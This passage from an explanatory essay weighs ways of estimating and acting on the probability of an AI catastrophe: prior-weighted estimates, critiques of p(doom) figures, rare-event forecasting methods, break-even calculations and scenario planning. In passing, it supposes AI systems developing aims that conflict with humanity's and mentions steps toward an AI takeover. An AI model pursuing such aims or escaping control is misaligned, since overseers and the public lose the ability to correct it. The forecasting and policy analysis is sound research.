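Statisticians have a more precise version of conservatism, which is to move an uncertain estimate part of the way towards a prior, the probability that seemed reasonable before looking at the details. For an estimate *p* and a prior *q*, one way to do this is to take a weighted geometric mean of their odds:

new odds = (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*w* × (*q*/(1 − *q*))^(1 − *w*)

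The weight *w*, from 0 to 1, is how much the forecaster trusts the detailed estimate. Suppose an analysis gives a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a cautious forecaster sets *w* at 0.5.

| Prior | Estimate after moving halfway |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 25% |

People who distrust a complicated argument fall back on what they believed before it, so caution can lower or raise an estimate. A sceptic who starts from the rarity of catastrophes cuts the estimate to a tenth. Someone like Nate Soares, who thinks many things must go right for humanity to survive, may consider 50% a modest starting point and so raises the estimate to 25%.

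The method works well for estimates like a baseball player's batting average early in the season, because hundreds of other players' averages provide a prior that everyone can accept. For AI catastrophe, the prior depends on the choice of base rate, which is already a large part of the dispute. A forecaster can therefore call an estimate conservative only relative to a stated prior. Publishing the prior, the detailed estimate and the weight separately would at least let readers who reject the prior replace it and keep the rest of the work.

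## The objection that the event has no precedent

Many critics would prefer that forecasters publish no estimate, because nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened. This objection reached a wide audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote a post accusing leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade soon became a common target for critics.

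*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) calls the estimate "a hunch with a percent sign". *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) agrees that AI poses serious risks but argues that people at AI companies should describe them without a probability, because listeners assume that an expert's number rests on evidence. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) points out that most probabilities people encounter, such as rain forecasts and surgery odds, come from an established procedure. A client would be angry to learn that a financial adviser had guessed a 0.05% chance of ruin.

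Some people who give estimates admit that they are guessing. Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance at 10% to 20% but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The terms of an estimate, such as its deadline, can also change as people repeat it. Shendruk gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030, about six years too early.

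### Three ways to justify a probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, made the most careful version of the argument in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that a one-off event can have a probability, and they don't mind forecasts of extinction as academic work. They object to governments relying on them, for these reasons:

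1. A state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a probability must therefore be able to explain it, especially if the policy is costly and some people bear more of the cost than others.
2. One possible explanation is past frequencies. Insurers can use them because their estimates of accident risk might vary by only 20% or so with the choice of data. For AI extinction, the proposed reference classes reveal nothing about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
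3. Another is a tested theory, such as the physics behind estimates of asteroid risk. Nobody has such a theory of technological progress and government.
4. That leaves personal judgment. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by AI at 12% or more and another quarter at 0.25% or less. Their written reasons were mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.
5. A good track record can justify trusting someone's judgment without an explanation, but nobody has a record on events like this one.

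To support the fifth step, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that the other would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting a better Brier score.

This comparison exaggerates the difficulty because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true chance below 1%. About 100,000 questions would be enough to detect the difference in skill, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event that rare. Researchers could run such a test on floods or accidents. The harder problem is that skill at forecasting floods or accidents may not carry over to AI, and asking more of those questions wouldn't solve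 it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. One reason they give is that people who find AI frightening are more likely to join the field, which is plausible and fits the differences between panels. They add that an unsure forecaster has reason to report the high end of their range, because some scoring rules severely penalize a forecast near zero if the event happens. But someone who thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be right should report the average, about 5%, and that isn't a bias. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out possible underestimates, on the grounds that people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. This is a political principle, and someone who thinks the public never agreed to bear the risk could put the burden on developers instead.

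### Deciding without a number

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make estimates. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, considers any guess a wild one, according to Scribner, but he also compares two probabilities when he says that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", a word that could mean 1% to one reader and one in a billion to another.

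Decisions also contain estimates. Suppose a measure costs *C* and would remove a fraction *r* of the risk of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of *L*. If the catastrophe has probability *p*, the expected benefit is *p* × *r* × *L*, so the measure is worth its cost if

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

An official who rejects the measure has acted as if *p* were below this threshold. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that asking people for *p* will produce a good answer. The official may have rejected the measure because they doubted it would work or thought it illegitimate.

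A guess can be worse than no number if someone acts on it. titotal compares two guesses in discussing the view that made-up statistics improve decisions. People who don't know the population of Tanzania can still rule out ten thousand and 20 billion, which limits their error. A guess at the probability of a catastrophe has no such lower limit. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because a lower number would seem overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his guess is about 700 times too high.

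Numerical estimates make contradictions easier to notice. Someone might put the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, give a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid, and say that such an attack would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. The last two answers imply a total risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times their original figure. The contradiction would have been hard to notice if they had said only that a catastrophe was "extremely unlikely" and that an attack would make them "much more worried".

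Defenders also value the way forecasts change with the news. On Metaculus, the combined forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were still ruling it out. But those forecasters could watch troops gather and knew of many earlier invasions. When estimates of AI risk rise, it is harder to tell whether the forecasters have learned something or just become more anxious.

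Waiting for better evidence also has risks. Ajeya Cotra is very concerned about AI but was more sympathetic to the 2024 essay than most people who share that concern. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court, which excludes some informative evidence so that people with different biases can agree on the rest. This makes science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about 80 years before scientists reached even a rough consensus. If AI is as dangerous as Hubinger thinks, a similar delay would be far too long.

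### Six reasons why rare events are hard to predict

Goodwin and Wright had reached a similar conclusion about rare, high-impact events in general in 2010. They call an event predictable if people can give it a well-calibrated probability, even a tiny one. A lottery result is predictable in this sense, because every set of numbers in the UK draw they describe has the same chance of about 1 in 14 million. They name six causes of poor predictability:

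1. There are few past cases, or none.
2. The past cases are out of date or include no extreme ones.
3. The statistical model is wrong. Many financial models assume that changes in share prices follow a normal distribution, but under that assumption the Black Monday crash of 1987 should happen once in several billion lifetimes of the universe.
4. Forecasters are mistaken about what causes what.
5. Cognitive biases distort their judgment. In one study, more than 80% of entrepreneurs gave their own business at least a 70% chance of success, though the survival rate for new businesses can be as low as 33%.
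6. Forecasters look at the problem from a single angle, which Goodwin and Wright call frame blindness.

They then assessed eight methods against these causes. The table summarizes their judgments on whether each method helps. A dash means that the problem doesn't apply.

| Method | Few cases | Unsuitable cases | Wrong model | False causes | Biases | Frame blindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
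| Statistical forecasting | no | no | no | no | partly | no |
| Expert judgment | perhaps | no | – | no | no | no |
| Decomposition | perhaps | no | – | no | partly | no |
| Structured analogies | partly | no | – | no | partly | no |
| Statistics adjusted by judgment | perhaps | no | mixed evidence | no | no | no |
| Delphi | in principle | in principle | – | no | in principle | partly |
| Prediction markets | perhaps | perhaps | – | no | partly | no |
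| Scenario planning | yes | no | – | no | no | only with outsiders |

Five of the six causes clearly apply to AI catastrophe. The exception, a wrong statistical model, matters less because few of the estimates come from statistical models. The column on false causes is the most worrying, because none of the methods reliably corrects them and the dispute about AI is largely about causes, such as whether training will give capable systems dangerous aims. Delphi panelists can exchange reasons, but they may all hold the same false theory.

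Experts on AI risk also lack the feedback that would correct their biases. Weather forecasters get plenty of feedback, and their probabilities are very well calibrated. Life insurance underwriters get little, because a customer may die 20 years into a policy. Insurers judge trainee underwriters by how closely they agree with senior colleagues. One study found that experienced underwriters were not much better than lay people. Newcomers to a field where nobody can check the answers may likewise learn to agree with respected figures.

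Goodwin and Wright conclude that every method they reviewed has fundamental weaknesses. The only remedies they see are for an organisation to protect itself against bad surprises with spare capacity, flexibility and diversity, or to have people challenge its thinking. Many of the table's verdicts are the reviewers' judgments, not measurements. The review also predates the Good Judgment Project. Later research has shown more clearly how well good forecasters can predict events a few months ahead, but the cases and feedback are still missing.

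### New events with familiar parts

In their review, Goodwin and Wright are more hopeful about rare events that follow from common ones. They suggest drawing a tree of the events that could lead up to the rare one, because many of these may happen often enough for forecasters to count them.

Scientists can estimate the risk of a globally catastrophic asteroid impact even though they have never observed one. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this estimate because it concerns a purely physical system. But titotal notes that even in this case nobody has data on whether people would manage to deflect a large asteroid.

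If one necessary step has a well-measured, low probability, it limits the estimate for the whole catastrophe. The record of biological attacks may provide such a limit for some kinds of misuse. But the steps toward an AI takeover that have good precedents, such as companies racing each other and governments regulating late, are quite likely, so they barely limit the total. The steps that could make the total small, such as AI systems developing aims that conflict with ours, have no precedents.

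Alon Orlitsky, an engineer at the University of California, San Diego, draws a similar distinction in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). Orlitsky argues that nobody can predict a one-off, yes-or-no event such as a nuclear war next year, but that rare events within a large set are manageable. The Good–Turing formula, which grew out of wartime codebreaking, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before:

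number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of observations

Orlitsky and his students applied the formula to more than 50,000 terrorist incidents in some 12,000 cities. Their predictions for cities with few or no attacks tracked the actual numbers well.

The formula could be applied to AI too. Shendruk mentions a database of over 1,600 incidents in which AI allegedly caused harm or nearly did. If 80 of 1,600 reports were each the only one of its kind, the next report would have about a 5% chance of describing a new kind of incident. That estimate would be useful to a regulator, but it wouldn't show how many people the new kind of incident could kill.

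In *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox judged the available methods by their rigour, treatment of uncertainty, accessibility to researchers with few resources, and usefulness for communication and policy. They found no single best method, but complained that people who study existential risk often cite figures from poor applications of a method when better ones are available. A reply, *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (2020), adds that easier methods tend to give worse results, and argues that decision makers only sometimes need the probability.

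### One decision at 0.5% and at 10%

An invented example shows when they need it. Suppose a government's advisers disagree about whether the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 0.5% or 10%. The catastrophe would kill 5 million of the country's 50 million people, a loss of $10 trillion if the government values each life at $2 million. The government is considering two measures.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Benefit at 0.5% | Benefit at 10% | Break-even probability |
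|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing and incident reporting | $1 billion | 5% | $2.5 billion | $50 billion | 0.2% |
| A long pause in developing more capable AI | $100 billion | 20% | $10 billion | $200 billion | 5% |

Testing is worth its cost whether the probability is 0.5% or 10%, so the advisers can start the programme without agreeing on the number. The pause would lose $90 billion at 0.5% and gain $100 billion at 10%, so to decide on it they need to know whether the risk is above or below 5%.

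The other inputs are also uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If so, no probability of catastrophe would justify a pause as a way to reduce that risk. A reader asked how they could be confident of this when they considered forecasts so unreliable. The question is fair, because the effect of a pause is at least as hard to predict as the risk itself.

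Values can matter as much as probabilities. If the government also counted future generations and decided that the loss was a thousand times larger, the break-even probability would fall to 0.005%, and both advisers would support the pause. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists.

Some arguments for action still depend on the size of the risk, even though they seem to need no estimate of it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers doesn't know how worried to be about extinction, but he writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that if mathematicians could reduce its probability by 0.1%, the expected saving would be over eight million lives. That figure requires a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, so the risk must be at least that large to begin with. Mathematicians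 would need to remove a hundredth of the risk if it is 10%, but more than a quarter if it is 0.38%, the superforecasters' estimate.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that at least a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. This minimum is easier to defend than a precise estimate, and it may be enough to support the testing programme. But it doesn't settle whether to pause, and the essay leaves the form of the response open.

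### Ranges and scenarios

Forecasters could give a range, such as 0.5% to 10%, without choosing a number within it. Philosophers and statisticians call this an imprecise probability. It avoids implying more knowledge than anyone has, and it is enough to make a decision whenever the whole range lies on one side of the break-even point, as it does for testing.

When the range includes the break-even point, the government's choice depends on its decision rule. If it cautiously chooses the option with the least bad worst case, it will pause, because at a 10% risk the expected loss is $1 trillion without the pause and $900 billion with it, including the pause's cost. If it accepts an expensive measure only when the measure pays for itself throughout the range, it will reject the pause. The government would in effect be acting on the 10% estimate under the first rule and the 0.5% estimate under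 the second.

Averaging the two numbers leaves the same problem, because the decision then depends on which average is used. The arithmetic mean is 5.25%, just enough to justify the pause, but the geometric mean of odds gives 2.3%, which is too low. Someone also has to choose the ends of the range, and a single extreme forecaster can move either end a long way.

Scenario planning does not use probabilities. Harford questions whether exchanging p(doom) estimates is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI. He retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could have led the company to make bad decisions.

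In the version Goodwin and Wright describe, participants look for the two groups of uncertainties that matter most and are hardest to resolve. They choose two outcomes for each and combine these into four stories about the future. For AI, the first uncertainty might be whether progress is fast or slow, and the second whether advanced systems are easy or hard to control. A government could then check its plans against each story without estimating any probabilities. If its safety agency needs three years to approve a test, the plan fails in both stories with fast progress.

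There is very little evidence that scenario planning improves decisions. Goodwin and Wright found only one study of its effect on company performance, with responses from just 22 water firms and 25 IT consultancies. One of the two had helped to run a scenario exercise at a large European bank shortly before the subprime mortgage crisis. The directors showed no awareness of the coming crisis, and the bank was considering lending more to risky borrowers. Goodwin and Wright recommend inviting outsiders with contrary views, but they don't know whether this would have helped the bank.

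Detailed stories can also make people too confident that events will unfold as described. Once the government has to divide a budget among the four futures, it needs some idea of how likely each one is. Splitting the money equally would often amount to treating them as equally likely.

### Policies that suit many estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also want forecasters to focus on milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, for which a forecaster's past accuracy is informative.

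They have since described in more detail what they expect from AI and how governments should respond. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a separate species. Later that year, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) looked for agreement with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. The policies it discusses include independent audits, transparency from developers, keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, and preventing AI from improving itself without monitoring. The last of these would restrict some AI development, although the 2024 essay opposed such restrictions.

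Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They want society's resilience to become central to managing the risks, alongside work on making AI systems safe. This is close to Goodwin and Wright's first remedy, since spare hospital capacity or backup systems for a power grid would help in many kinds of disaster. They also plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research, to get early warning of larger effects. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers.

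The case for such policies is that people can adopt them without first agreeing on a probability, and the talks with the *AI 2027* team suggest that this is realistic. But a policy that is worthwhile at every estimate may still be far too weak at the higher ones. In the example, testing removes a twentieth of the risk. An adviser who started at 0.5% would be left with 0.475% and might reasonably be satisfied, while one who started at 10% would still face 9.5% and would keep arguing for the pause.
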